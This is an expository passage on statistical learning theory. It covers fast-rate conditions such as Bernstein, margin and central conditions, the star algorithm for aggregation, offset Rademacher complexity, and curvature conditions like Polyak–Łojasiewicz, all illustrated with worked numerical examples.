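For text, nobody can calculate λ* directly, since that requires the Bayes predictor and the best predictor in the class. Training the same model twice can give a lower bound on the factor in the inequality. If both runs have excess risk of at most r and their predictions differ by a squared distance of d², the factor is at least d²/(4r), which is 25 when r = 0.001 and d² = 0.1. But r is defined relative to f*, which is unknown. Agreement between the runs also would not show that the factor is small, because there may be a distant function with nearly the same risk that training never reaches. *Fast learning rates with heavy-tailed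 losses* describes its version of the Bernstein condition as the most difficult condition to verify in practice, even though functions far from f* satisfy it automatically under the paper's assumptions.

### Margins in classification

For right-or-wrong loss, the natural assumption concerns how noisy the labels are. Let y be −1 or +1, and let η(x) be the average label at x. The Bayes classifier predicts the sign of η(x). Predicting the opposite sign raises the error rate at x by |η(x)|, which is small where the two labels are almost equally likely. Mistakes on these inputs are the hardest to detect, because a classifier can make many of them and still have almost the same error rate as the Bayes classifier.

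Tsybakov's condition, also called the low-noise condition, limits how many such inputs there are:

P(|η(x)| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^q for every t > 0.

Suppose a classifier's error rate exceeds the Bayes error rate by r. The region where |η| ≤ t has probability at most C·t^q, and the classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier outside that region with probability at most r/t. Choosing t = r^(1/(q+1)) makes both bounds of order r^(q/(q+1)). The second moment of the excess loss equals the probability of disagreement, so it is at most a constant times r^β, with β = q/(q + 1).

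This is a weaker form of the Bernstein condition, and for small classes it gives a rate of n^(−1/(2−β)), as van Erven and colleagues set out. For q = 1 the rate is n^(−2/3). This case arises, for example, when x is uniform on [−1, 1] and η(x) = x. A classifier that switches sign at 0.2 instead of 0 disagrees with the Bayes classifier on 10% of inputs, but its error rate is only 0.01 higher.

The hard-margin condition is the limiting case, where |η(x)| is at least some h > 0 for all inputs. The probability of disagreement is then at most r/h, and the rate is 1/n. With noiseless labels, h = 1 and the probability of disagreement equals r. Yan derives this case in a few lines in *Chapter 6 Fast rate under margin condition*.

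These results compare classifiers with the Bayes classifier, and their benefit can vanish if the class does not contain the Bayes classifier. Suppose the labels are noiseless, 50.5% of inputs have the label +1, and the class contains only the two constant classifiers. The hard-margin condition holds with h = 1, but the two classifiers disagree on every input while their error rates differ by only 0.01. With 10,000 examples, ERM picks the worse one with probability 0.16, as before.

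Under a hard margin, rates can be faster than 1/n. Suppose we fit a function f̂ to the labels by squared loss and classify by its sign. This classifier can differ from the Bayes classifier only where f̂(x) misses η(x) by at least h. Once f̂ is within h of η everywhere, the excess classification error is therefore zero, even though f̂ still differs from η.

*Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers* (Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) proves such rates for deep feed-forward networks. Earlier bounds for networks outside the kernel regime were no faster than 1/n. One of these, quoted in the paper for sparse networks, has exponent β(q + 1)/(β(q + 2) + d), where β is now the smoothness of η and d is the number of input coordinates. With β = 1 and d = 10, the exponent is 0.15 for q = 1, 0.5 for q = 10 and 0.90 for q = 100, and it approaches 1 as q grows.

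Their networks minimise squared loss plus a penalty on the weights, and they clip the outputs to a fixed range. Under the hard-margin condition, the excess error falls as n^(−α), where α can be as large as we like if η is smooth enough. Under Tsybakov's condition, α can be close to 1, but it is lower when the loss is flatter around its minimisers. For ReLU and many other activations, η counts as smooth if networks can approximate it efficiently relative to the distribution of the inputs. For tanh and sigmoid networks, η only needs enough continuous derivatives. In a simplified version of the problem where another network generated the labels and the trained network can reproduce it exactly, the excess error falls exponentially.

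The result assumes that training finds the global minimum of the penalised loss. It also concerns error rates relative to the Bayes classifier, so it does not show that a misspecified network of fixed size attains a fast rate in squared or log loss.

Open-ended text is unlikely to have a hard margin. If we treat the most likely next word as the correct class, its probability must exceed the runner-up's by at least a fixed gap in every context. After "They have two children, a", the words "boy" and "girl" are about equally likely. A language model's probabilities could suggest a value of q, but q depends on how often the true probabilities are nearly equal, and the model only estimates these. The margin condition is more plausible for tasks with one correct answer, such as arithmetic.

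### When the best loss is small

If the loss lies between 0 and C, its square is at most C times the loss. The second moment of the loss is therefore at most C·R(f), so the loss of a low-risk function also has low variance. If the best function in the class has zero risk, the excess loss equals the loss itself, and the Bernstein condition follows immediately, as Bartlett and colleagues point out.

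For right-or-wrong loss, a classifier with error rate r makes no mistakes on n examples with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−rn). Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of N classifiers that fits the sample perfectly has an error rate of at most log(N/δ)/n. For a million classifiers, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.0017, compared with about 0.06 for the general bound from uniform deviations.

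The benefit shrinks gradually as the best risk rises. For N functions, the excess risk of ERM is at most of order

√(C·R(f*)·log N / n) + C·log N / n.

With C = 1, lowering R(f*) from 1 to 0.01 makes the first term ten times smaller. For squared loss, the earlier bound with √A is at least as good, because R(f*) includes the noise and A does not. But the bound with R(f*) covers any bounded, non-negative loss.

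For infinite classes under squared loss, Bartlett and colleagues bound the risk of every f in F by the sum of a constant times the training loss, a term of order (log n)⁴ times the square of the class's Rademacher complexity, and a term of order log(1/δ)/n. Rademacher complexity measures how well F can fit random signs. Squaring it speeds up the rate, since a complexity of √(d/n) becomes d/n. But with d = 1 and constants set to one, the logarithmic factor means that (log n)⁴/n falls below 1/√n only at about 200 billion examples.

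This condition is the easiest to check, because any trained model's loss on held-out data estimates an upper bound on R(f*). Next-word prediction does not meet it. The standard transformer that Dong and colleagues trained on Wikitext-103 had a log perplexity of 2.78, and no predictor can bring the loss close to zero, because most contexts allow several continuations. On tasks with one correct answer, a model can come close to zero loss, and the low-loss bound is then informative.

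### The central condition

Van Erven and colleagues bring several of these assumptions together in what they call the central condition. It holds with parameter η > 0 (a number, unrelated to the η(x) above) if

E[exp(η·(loss of f* − loss of f))] ≤ 1 for every f in F.

As with the likelihood ratios earlier, the chance that f's total loss over n independent examples is at least t lower than f*'s is therefore at most exp(−ηt). A larger η makes worse functions less likely to look much better than f* by luck.

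For N functions with losses between 0 and V, this leads to an excess risk for ERM of at most

5·max(V, 1/η)·(log N + log(1/δ))/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Mehta and Williamson had earlier proved the same bound with 6 in place of 5, under the name stochastic mixability.

In the two-constants example with mean 0.01, the loss of +1 minus the loss of −1 is −4y. The expectation is then 0.505·e^(−4η) + 0.495·e^(4η), which is at most 1 for η up to ¼·log(0.505/0.495), or 0.005. With δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.37, but the wrong constant's excess risk is only 0.04. The bound guarantees the right choice once it falls below 0.04, which takes about 92,000 examples. ERM needs about 27,000 to choose correctly with 95% probability.

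The Bernstein constant in this example is 400, and 2/400 is also 0.005. To see why they match, let Z be the excess loss of f. For small η, E[exp(−ηZ)] is about 1 − η·E[Z] + η²·E[Z²]/2, which is at most 1 when η ≤ 2E[Z]/E[Z²]. Van Erven and colleagues prove that for bounded losses the two conditions are equivalent up to constants, with η inversely proportional to the Bernstein constant. The weaker version with the exponent β corresponds to letting η shrink with the excess risk.

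For a single fixed distribution and bounded losses, they also show that some form of the condition strong enough to give rates faster than 1/√n holds exactly when functions whose risk approaches the minimum also have losses that approach those of f*. No such form holds if a function with different losses ties with f* for the minimum risk.

The equivalence fails when the loss is unbounded. Suppose the data are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the class contains the normal densities with variance 1 and any mean m. Under log loss, the excess loss of the density with mean m has mean m²/2 and second moment m² + m⁴/4. The ratio of the second moment to the mean is 2 + m²/2, which is 52 for m = 10 and about 5,000 for m = 100, so no single Bernstein constant works. Yet ERM has almost no chance of choosing densities this bad at any sample size, and its expected excess risk, which here is that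 of maximum likelihood, is 1/(2n). The central condition holds with η = 1, because a large loss for f only makes the exponential smaller.

Conversely, under squared loss with heavy-tailed labels, the central condition can fail while the Bernstein condition holds. If the density of y falls only as a power of y, such as y⁻⁶, the exponential in the central condition has an infinite expectation, so the condition fails for every η. The Bernstein condition can still hold because it needs only a few finite moments.

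For log loss, the exponential is a power of a likelihood ratio, and with η = 1 the condition becomes E[p/p*] ≤ 1, which convex sets of densities satisfy. Van Erven and colleagues show that this inequality holds exactly when no mixture of members has a lower expected log loss than p* under the distribution that generates the data, so a non-convex set can also satisfy it.

If the set contains only two heads probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8, and the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best member is 0.8. Mixing the two can give exactly 0.7, so the condition fails for η = 1. It holds for smaller η as long as 4^η ≤ 0.7/0.3, so the largest η that works is 0.61. For a coin with heads probability 0.51, the largest η is 0.029, and for a fair coin no positive η works.

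A language model's log loss can be very large, but mixing every prediction with 1% of a uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens keeps it to at most 15.4, because no token then has a probability below 2 × 10⁻⁷. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters also belongs to a finite class of N models, where log N is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰. If the central condition holds with η of at least 0.065, the bound on the excess risk falls below 1 after about 850 billion independent examples. The slow bound requires about 5.3 trillion, six times as many. To guarantee an excess risk below 0.1, the slow bound requires about sixty times as many examples as the fast one. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the number of tokens in a corpus overstates the number of independent examples.

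Nobody knows whether η is close to 0.065 for such a model, because estimating η, like estimating λ*, requires knowing the best model in the class. An average of two trained models often predicts better than either one, but this does not refute the condition for η = 1, since the best single model in the class might predict better than the average.

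## Predicting with mixtures from outside the class

The average of two models can beat both of them because squared loss is curved. For any functions f and g, expanding the squares gives

R((f + g)/2) = ½R(f) + ½R(g) − ¼E(f − g)².

Averaging f and g helps more the further apart they are. In the two-constants problem with mean 0.01, the constants have risks of 1.98 and 2.02, and their squared distance is 4. The risk of their average, the constant 0, is the mean of the two risks minus a quarter of the squared distance, which is 2 − 1 = 1. A learner that returns 0 has an excess risk of −0.98, which no proper learner can have.

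Averaging therefore reduces risk most at the near-ties that cause the slow rate. But averaging everything can increase risk. If y has mean 0.9, the constant +1 has risk 0.2 and the constant 0 has risk 1, so the learner has to use the data to decide how much to mix.

*Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation* (Audibert, 2009) calls this task model selection aggregation when F is finite. The mixture is only a means of predicting as well as the best single function in F.

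### The star algorithm

Audibert, in *Progressive mixture rules are deviation suboptimal*, proposed a method that needs only two rounds of ERM:

1. Run ERM over F and call the result ĝ.
2. For each f in F, form the segment of mixtures (1 − λ)ĝ + λf, with λ between 0 and 1.
3. Return the mixture f̂ with the lowest training loss on any of these segments.

The segments all start at ĝ, like the rays of a star. On each one, the best λ is the sample average of (y − ĝ)(f − ĝ) divided by the sample average of (f − ĝ)², clipped to [0, 1]. If F has N functions, the second round therefore takes N short calculations. If F is convex, the segments lie in F, so the second round changes nothing.

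With two constants, the only segment is the interval [−1, 1], so the algorithm returns the sample mean whichever constant ERM chose first.

The one-head class needs a limit on the readout, say |w| ≤ 2. Suppose the target is 1.01x₁ − x₂ and the sample is large enough to ignore noise. ERM returns 1.01x₁, with approximation error 1. Its best partner is −2x₂, with λ = 0.40, which gives the mixture 0.61x₁ − 0.80x₂ and an error of 0.203. If ERM had returned −x₂ instead, the second round would have paired it with 2x₁ and reached an error of 0.204. Choosing the wrong token therefore raises the error by 0.02 under ERM, but by less than 0.001 after the second round.

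For N functions and bounded data, Audibert showed that the star algorithm's excess risk is at most of order log(N/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. The dependence on N and n cannot be improved in general, because for some sets of N functions, every learner, proper or not, has an expected excess risk of at least order (log N)/n under some distribution.

### Recovering the inequality for convex classes

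In a convex class, excess risk is at least the squared distance from f*. The same derivative argument works on the sample, with training loss in place of risk and the ERM solution in place of f*. Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, prove that the star algorithm satisfies a weaker version of the sample inequality for any class. For every h in F,

Rₙ(h) − Rₙ(f̂) ≥ c·(sample average of (f̂ − h)²), with c = 1/18.

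A convex class has c = 1. The inequality holds for every sample, without any assumption about the distribution.

ERM can violate it badly. In the one-head example, the training losses of 1.01x₁ and −x₂ differ by 0.02, but the squared distance between the two functions is 2.02. After the second round, the mixture has a training loss 0.82 below that of −x₂ and a squared distance of 0.41 from −x₂.

*Localization, Convexity, and Star Aggregation* (Vijaykumar, 2021) improves the constant to 1/9 with a short proof. We can represent each function by the list of its n predictions, so that training loss measures the squared distance to the list of labels. If the training loss never drops below its value at b along the straight line from a to b, the derivative argument shows that the loss at a exceeds the loss at b by at least the squared distance between a and b.

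In a convex class, the line from h to f̂ has this property. In other classes, it may pass through points with a lower loss than f̂, because the star algorithm never searched that line. But the algorithm did search the line from ĝ to h, which restricts where h can be. Vijaykumar shows that a path of at most three straight pieces then leads from h to f̂, and that the derivative argument applies to each piece. One piece must cover at least a third of the distance, and squaring that third gives 1/9.

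### Offset Rademacher complexity

To turn the inequality into a bound on excess risk, set h = f*. This gives

R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ G − c·(sample average of (f̂ − f*)²),

where G is the amount by which the sample flatters f̂ in comparison with f*. For a fixed function at distance d from f*, the standard deviation of G is at most 4Md/√n when predictions and labels lie between −M and M. Replace G by this standard deviation. The right-hand side, 4Md/√n − c·d², is then never more than 4M²/(cn), however large d is. With M = 1, c = 1/9 and n = 10,000, that is 0.0036. Without the penalty, a function at distance 2 would give 0.08.

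The star algorithm chooses among many functions, so we need the largest value over all of them. Offset Rademacher complexity measures this with random signs sᵢ. For a set H of functions it is

E max (1/n) Σ [sᵢh(xᵢ) − c·h(xᵢ)²],

where the maximum is over h in H. If c = 0, it becomes the ordinary Rademacher complexity, as *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness* (2026) also notes. Liang and colleagues show that, for bounded data, the expected excess risk of the star algorithm is at most a constant times the offset complexity of a set that contains every possible f̂ − f*. The constant and the penalty depend on M.

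Local Rademacher complexity requires us to find the right radius around f* by solving a fixed-point equation. Here the penalty replaces that step, because for functions far from f* it is larger than any advantage they could have by chance.

For N functions, the calculation takes three lines. A random sign s satisfies E exp(ts) ≤ exp(t²/2), so for any single function h

E exp(2c·Σ[sᵢh(xᵢ) − c·h(xᵢ)²]) ≤ exp(Σ[2c²h(xᵢ)² − 2c²h(xᵢ)²]) = 1.

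The fluctuation and the penalty cancel exactly. Adding up over N functions bounds the expected exponential of the maximum by N, and taking logarithms gives an offset complexity of at most

log N/(2cn).

With N = 1,000, c = 1 and n = 10,000, this is 0.00035. The usual bound on the ordinary complexity for functions between −1 and 1, √(2 log N/n), is 0.037.

Now let H contain all linear combinations of p features. We can choose features that are uncorrelated on the sample and have mean square 1. The maximisation then splits into p separate problems, one for each weight w:

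max (wz − cw²) = z²/(4c),

where z is the average of the signs times the feature and has variance 1/n. The total is p/(4cn), or 0.00025 for p = 10 with the same c and n. For a well-specified linear model with noise variance σ², Liang and colleagues bring the noise into the calculation and obtain an excess risk of order σ²p/n, as for least squares.

The set of possible mixtures is infinite even if F is finite, and covering it adds a term of order log n/n to Liang and colleagues' bound. *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition* (Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius, 2022) avoids this term by using the fact that each mixture combines only two functions from F, and recovers the rate log(N/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

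For infinite classes, the extra segments add at most log(2/a) to the logarithm of the covering number at accuracy a, so they have little effect on the rate. A class with p bounded parameters therefore has a rate of order p·log n/n, whether or not it is convex. For richer classes, whose log covering number grows as (1/a)^α with α below 2, the rate is n^(−2/(2+α)), the same as for a convex class that contains the true function.

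Liang and colleagues also treat unbounded data, under an assumption about the inputs. For every function in H, the average of its square over the sample must be at least 71/72 of the true average. Heavy tails or rare inputs can make the required sample size very large.

### Exponential weights and Bayesian mixtures

An older approach mixes all N functions and gives more weight to those with lower loss. After i examples, each function's weight is proportional to exp(−η·(its total loss so far)), for some fixed η > 0. The progressive mixture averages the predictors obtained after 0, 1, …, n examples.

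If predictions and labels lie in an interval of length D, Audibert takes η = 1/(2D²). The function exp(−η·loss) is then concave in the prediction, so the mixture's loss on the next example is at most

−(1/η)·log(weighted average of exp(−η·loss)).

When we add these bounds over n + 1 successive examples, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total loss of the mixtures is at most that of the best function plus (log N)/η. Each mixture is tested on an example that was not used to build it, so the expected excess risk of their average is at most (log N)/(η(n + 1)). For N = 1,000, n = 10,000 and labels between −1 and 1, this bound is 0.0055.

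Under log loss we can take η = 1, which makes the weights Bayesian posterior probabilities under a uniform prior. The expected excess log loss of the progressive mixture is then at most log N/(n + 1), even if the class is misspecified and some losses are very large.

The averaging over sample sizes is essential, because posterior averaging by itself does not remove the slow rate. In the two-constants problem η is 1/8, and once the sample contains 20 more labels of −1 than of +1, the constant +1 has a weight of 0.00005. With 10,000 examples, imbalances of 100 are normal. Almost always, nearly all the final weight is therefore on a single constant, usually the one that ERM picks.

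Audibert shows that even the progressive mixture has a weakness, using two constants placed symmetrically around the middle of the label range. Suppose the mean is 0.01 and the mixture predicts the constant m. Its excess risk is

(1 − m)(0.02 − (1 + m)),

which is positive only if m is below −0.98. That happens when −1 has been the majority label for about 99% of the training run, which with 10,000 examples occurs in about 1% of samples. The excess risk can then reach 0.04. In most other samples the mixture beats both constants, often by several tenths, so the expected excess risk is still negative.

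Audibert proves more generally that the progressive mixture can have an excess risk of order √(log n/n) with a probability that falls only as a power of 1/n. At that probability, a bound of order log(1/δ)/n would allow an excess risk of only about log n/n. The star algorithm has no such bad samples here, because it returns the sample mean, which is close to zero in nearly every sample.

A proper learner's excess risk is never negative, so by Markov's inequality a small expected value limits how often it can be large. Kanade and colleagues point out that this argument fails for improper learners, because their excess risk can be negative on some samples and offset large positive values on others. They cite two estimators for linear regression that have optimal bounds on expected excess risk, but whose actual excess risk exceeds a fixed constant with constant probability at any sample size.

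### Log loss and other curved losses

Vijaykumar's three-piece path works for any loss with enough curvature. For log loss, the natural distance between two predictions is the difference between their losses. If every probability is at least some small q, the constant in the inequality is proportional to 1/log(1/q), whereas the corresponding constant for logistic regression, measured in log-odds, was proportional to q.

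The improvement comes from mixing probabilities instead of log-odds, which generally gives a predictor outside the model class. For k possible labels, d features and n examples, Vijaykumar's bound on the excess log loss is of order kd/n, times logarithmic factors in n, k and the size of the weights.

Fourth-power loss also benefits. The Bernstein argument gave n^(−2/3) for small classes, and Vijaykumar's analysis of the star algorithm gives 1/n up to logarithms.

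The constants in Vijaykumar's bound are large, however. For the earlier language model, with a billion 16-bit parameters and a log loss of at most 15.4, the bound falls below 1 after about 25 trillion independent examples, whereas the slow bound for ERM does so after 5.3 trillion. Vijaykumar's bound requires fewer examples only when the target excess risk is smaller. For a target of 0.1, it requires 250 trillion examples and the slow bound requires 530 trillion.

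### The price of the full convex hull

Since convexity gives fast rates, it may seem simpler to run ERM over all mixtures of functions in F. Lecué (2013), in *Empirical risk minimization is optimal for the convex aggregation problem*, determines the worst-case cost for N functions. Relative to the best mixture, the excess risk is of order N/n when N is at most √n, and of order

√(log(eN/√n)/n)

when N is larger. For n = 10,000 and N = 1,000, that is 0.018, compared with log N/n = 0.0007 for the star algorithm, with all constants set to one.

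The two numbers have different benchmarks, and the best mixture may be much better than the best single function. Using the hull can then be worthwhile, but in the worst case it is not. *On the optimality of the empirical risk minimization procedure* (Lecué and Mendelson, 2013) shows that ERM over the hull has the same remainder, up to logarithms, even when the aim is only to match the best single function. *Optimal exponential bounds for aggregation of density estimators* (2014) has a similar result for density estimation, in which hull ERM loses at least order 1/√n when n is about N².

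ERM over the hull estimates up to N weights, each of which can fit some noise, while the star algorithm chooses one partner and estimates one weight. Lecué remarks that segments work well here because they are convex, and so satisfy the Bernstein condition, but are hardly more complex than a pair of functions. In *Aggregation via empirical risk minimization*, Lecué and Mendelson disprove the conjecture that ERM over the full hull is optimal for matching the best function, then prove that ERM over the hull of a subset chosen using the data is optimal.

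For infinite classes, the rates themselves can differ. The convex hull of heads with 100 parameters each had a rate of n^(−0.505), while the star algorithm has a rate of 100·log n/n. With constants set to one, the star bound is five times smaller at n = 10⁸, but the hull bound is slightly smaller at n = 10⁶.

### Mixing neural networks

The mixture 0.61x₁ − 0.80x₂ of two one-head predictors needs two heads. For networks in general, the star algorithm roughly doubles the size of the predictor, but its guarantee only compares that predictor with the best network of the original size. A learner could instead run ERM over all networks of the doubled size, but that class is generally non-convex too.

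Ensembles, which average the predictions of several trained networks, are improper learners of the same kind. Plain averaging has no guarantee against a bad member. Kanade and colleagues analyse a safer method, the midpoint estimator, which averages the ERM solution with one other function, chosen so that the average fits the training data best. The other function must have a training loss close to the minimum, and the allowed gap grows with its distance from the ERM solution. This estimator also has an excess risk of order log(N/δ)/n.

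Zinchenko and Lishudi (2022) adapted the star algorithm to neural networks in *Star algorithm for NN ensembling*. They train d networks from different random starts and freeze them. They then add a new network, combine all d + 1 using non-negative weights that sum to 1, and train the new network and the weights together. In some runs the new network first trains alone as a warm-up, because its weight could otherwise fall to near zero before it has learnt anything.

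The experiments used house prices in Boston, Fashion-MNIST (70,000 small images of clothing) and the release years of 515,345 songs. They compared the method with a plain average of d + 1 separately trained networks and with one large network made of the same d + 1 blocks, trained all at once.

| Data set | Measure | Star with warm-up | Plain average | One large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, d = 5 | Squared error | 9.66 ± 0.32 | 10.17 ± 0.62 | 12.12 ± 1.60 |
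| Fashion-MNIST, d = 3 | Accuracy | 91.3% ± 0.4 | 91.0% ± 0.3 | 90.5% ± 0.4 |
| Songs, d = 5 | Squared error | 75.62 ± 0.06 | 75.74 ± 0.06 | 76.23 ± 0.19 |

The star method generally does best, but its lead over plain averaging is small. Plain averaging is ahead by 0.1 points on Fashion-MNIST with d = 2, and it also beats the star method on the song data when the warm-up is left out. The results are averages over only three to five runs, and the Boston experiments covered about 100 settings. The networks were also small, because larger ones took too much computation to train. The experiments show that the method is practical, but they do not test its rate because each comparison uses a single sample size.

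### When training is not exact

The inequality behind the star algorithm assumes that both rounds find a global minimum of the training loss. Zinchenko and Lishudi allow for errors. If the first round ends within Δ₁ of its minimum and the second within Δ₂, the inequality holds with constant 1/36 and an extra term of order Δ₁ + Δ₂. For a fixed architecture with at most s non-zero parameters, they bound the expected excess risk by a quantity of order

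s·d·log n/n + Δ₁ + Δ₂.

The rate stays at 1/n only if the training errors Δ₁ and Δ₂ also shrink as 1/n. At n = 10,000, both rounds must come within about 0.0001 of the global minimum. We can sometimes check this for squared loss, because the minimum cannot be negative, so a training loss of 0.0001 is within 0.0001 of it. When the labels are noisy and the network does not fit them exactly, we don't know the minimum, so we don't know Δ₁ or Δ₂. Vijaykumar leaves finding an efficient algorithm as an open problem even for logistic regression, where the first round is convex.

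For linear predictors, Kanade and colleagues show that gradient descent, stopped at the right time, can replace exact minimisation. It satisfies an inequality of the same type, even when the benchmark is a non-convex set of weights. The right stopping time depends on the best weights in that set, which the learner does not know. The proof also assumes that the training loss is convex in the weights, which is not true for networks.

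Applying the star algorithm to networks that are already trained is more practical. Audibert describes the general scheme, which uses one part of the data to train the candidates and the other to combine them. For a fixed list of networks, the second part requires only the short calculations for λ, so there is no optimisation error. With 20 networks and 10,000 held-out examples, the star algorithm's rate, log N/n, is 0.0003. Choosing the single network with the lowest held-out loss can lead to excess risk of order √(log N/n), or 0.017, and Audibert's lower bound for selectors also applies to cross-validation. The benchmark is the best of the 20 trained networks, which may be much worse than the best network the architecture can represent.

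## Curvature of the risk around its minimum

The star algorithm gets its fast rate by allowing predictors outside the class. A learner restricted to a non-convex class can also get a fast rate if the risk rises steeply enough as the parameters move away from their best values. Theorems that rely on this condition measure distance between parameter settings rather than between functions.

### From growth to a fast rate

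Write R(θ) for the risk of f_θ, R* for the lowest risk over the allowed parameters, and dist(θ) for the distance from θ to the nearest minimiser. Suppose that two conditions hold for some μ > 0 and G:

- Growth: R(θ) − R* ≥ (μ/2)·dist(θ)².
- Lipschitz losses: on every example, the losses of θ and θ′ differ by at most G·‖θ − θ′‖.

The second moment of the loss difference between θ and its nearest minimiser is then at most G²·dist(θ)², which is at most (2G²/μ)·(R(θ) − R*). This is the Bernstein condition with constant 2G²/μ, except that the benchmark minimiser may depend on θ. For a model with p bounded parameters, the earlier argument then bounds the excess risk of ERM by order (G²/μ)·p·log n/n. This argument doesn't require the class or the risk to be convex.

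With one parameter, the proof takes a few lines. Let θ range over an interval with a single minimiser θ*, and let Δ be the largest gap on that interval between the slope of the training loss and the slope of the risk. If we move from θ* to θ, the change in training loss differs from the change in risk by at most Δ·|θ − θ*|. ERM returns a θ̂ whose training loss is no higher than that of θ*. With h = |θ̂ − θ*|, this gives

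(μ/2)·h² ≤ R(θ̂) − R(θ*) ≤ Δ·h.

So h is at most 2Δ/μ, and the excess risk is at most 2Δ²/μ. For smooth losses, Δ is of order 1/√n, and squaring it gives the fast rate of 1/n. If Δ = 0.02 and μ = 1, the bound is 0.0008. If μ = 0.01 instead, the bound is 0.08. This is worse than the bound of 0.04 that Δ·h gives without any growth condition on an interval of length 2.

For a non-convex example, let the loss be θ² + 3sin²θ − 2θz, where the data z have mean 0 and variance 1. The risk is θ² + 3sin²θ, which has its minimum at 0 and is never below θ², so μ = 2. The slope gap is twice the sample mean of z at every θ, and the bound on the expected excess risk is 4/n. The actual expected excess risk is about 1/(4n), because the risk near zero is about 4θ². The bound is 16 times larger because the growth condition also has to hold at θ = ±π, where the sine term vanishes.

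### Four conditions compared

The Hessian of the risk is its matrix of second derivatives, and the Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures along perpendicular directions. The table compares four conditions on the risk.

| Condition | Requirement | Curve of minimisers allowed? | Stationary points with higher risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity near θ* | All Hessian eigenvalues are at least μ in a ball around θ* | Not in the ball | Only outside the ball |
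| Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) | ½‖∇R(θ)‖² ≥ μ·(R(θ) − R*) | Yes | No |
| Quadratic growth | R(θ) − R* ≥ (μ/2)·dist(θ)² | Yes | Yes |
| Error bound with exponent β | dist(θ)² ≤ α·(R(θ) − R*)^β | Yes | Yes |

*Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) shows how such conditions relate for functions with Lipschitz gradients. Strong convexity over the whole parameter space implies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which implies quadratic growth. For convex functions, PL and quadratic growth are equivalent.

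PL implies quadratic growth because it bounds the length of the path of steepest descent from θ. Along this path, √(R − R*) falls by at least √(μ/2) per unit of length, so the path reaches a minimiser within a length of √(2(R(θ) − R*)/μ). The distance from θ to the nearest minimiser is therefore at most this length.

PL also makes gradient descent converge geometrically to the minimum risk. If no Hessian eigenvalue exceeds L, each step with step size 1/L multiplies the gap R − R* by at most 1 − μ/L. Karimi and colleagues give μ = 1/32 for θ² + 3sin²θ, where L is 8, so about 590 steps are enough to reduce the gap tenfold, even though the function is not convex.

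Quadratic growth alone gives no such guarantee. In the earlier model f(x) = abx, with x = ±1 and a best slope of 1, the excess risk is (ab − 1)². The minimisers form the hyperbola ab = 1, and the risk is not strongly convex near any of them. PL holds with μ = 2 wherever a² + b² ≥ 1, but it fails at the origin, where the gradient is zero and the excess risk is 1. Quadratic growth holds everywhere with μ = 1, because changing (a + b)/√2 while keeping (a − b)/√2 fixed reaches the hyperbola within a distance of √2·|ab − 1|. Gradient descent can therefore get stuck at the saddle at the origin, but exact ERM is unaffected.

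*Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization* (2022) makes the same distinction and gives a stronger growth condition that does imply PL. If the gradient's norm is at least μ times the distance to the nearest minimiser, PL holds with constant μ²/L, because the excess risk is at most L/2 times the squared distance.

### Slower growth and slower rates

The error bound also covers risks that are flatter than a parabola near their minimum. If the risk grows as |θ|^q, the squared distance to the minimiser, dist², equals r^β, where r is the excess risk and β = 2/q. With Lipschitz losses, the second moment of the excess loss is then at most G²α·r^β. The sampling noise is of order √(r^β/n), so it can mask an excess risk of r only while r^(2−β) is below about 1/n.

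Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Rates of ERM and Stochastic Approximation*, prove this rate for ERM with p parameters. With probability at least 1 − δ and a large enough sample, the excess risk is at most of order

((p·log n + log(1/δ))/n)^(1/(2−β)).

The sample sizes in the next table set constants, logarithms and p to one.

| Growth of the risk | β | Rate | n for an excess risk of 0.001 |
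|---|---|---|---|
| θ² | 1 | n^(−1) | 1,000 |
| \|θ\|³ | 2/3 | n^(−3/4) | 10,000 |
| θ⁴ | 1/2 | n^(−2/3) | 32,000 |
| θ¹⁰ | 1/5 | n^(−5/9) | 250,000 |
| No growth condition | 0 | n^(−1/2) | 1,000,000 |

A sharp corner also gives β = 1. For example, if w is restricted so that w·x stays between −1 and 1, the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·w·x), has risk 1 − w·E[yx], which is linear in w. If the allowed weights form a polyhedron, the risk rises at least linearly from its set of minimisers, and Liu and colleagues get a rate of p/n up to logarithms, even though the risk has no curvature. They also give a one-pass algorithm that attains the same power of n without knowing β, and its bound does not depend explicitly on p.

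The theorem allows the loss on a single example to be non-convex in the parameters, but it requires the true risk to be convex in them. This rules out the model abx as well as transformers. The variance calculation doesn't need the risk to be convex, so the difficulty for a transformer is proving that the risk grows away from its minimum.

### Matching the critical points of training loss and risk

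Several theorems replace convexity of the risk with other assumptions about its landscape. In *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, Mei, Bai and Montanari (2017) study when the training loss has the same critical points (points with zero gradient) as the true risk. They assume that the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a single example have light tails and that the Hessian changes smoothly with θ. Once n exceeds a constant times p·log p, the gradient and Hessian of the training loss match those of the true risk up to errors of order √(p·log n/n) for all θ in a ball.

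The main condition is that the true risk is strongly Morse. Every Hessian eigenvalue must be at least η in absolute value wherever the gradient is shorter than some ε, and the gradient must be longer than ε on the boundary of the ball. With enough data, each critical point of the risk then corresponds to exactly one critical point of the training loss, with minima matched to minima and saddles to saddles. The distance between matched points is of order √(p·log n/n)/η. Since the risk is quadratic near a minimum, the risk at a minimum of the training loss exceeds the risk at the corresponding minimum of the true risk by order p·log n/n.

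Mei and colleagues apply the method to three problems. For classification with a single sigmoid-type unit and for robust regression, the training loss has one local minimum, and gradient descent converges to it exponentially fast. For an equal mixture of two Gaussians, the training loss has two global minima, which differ only in the order of the Gaussians.

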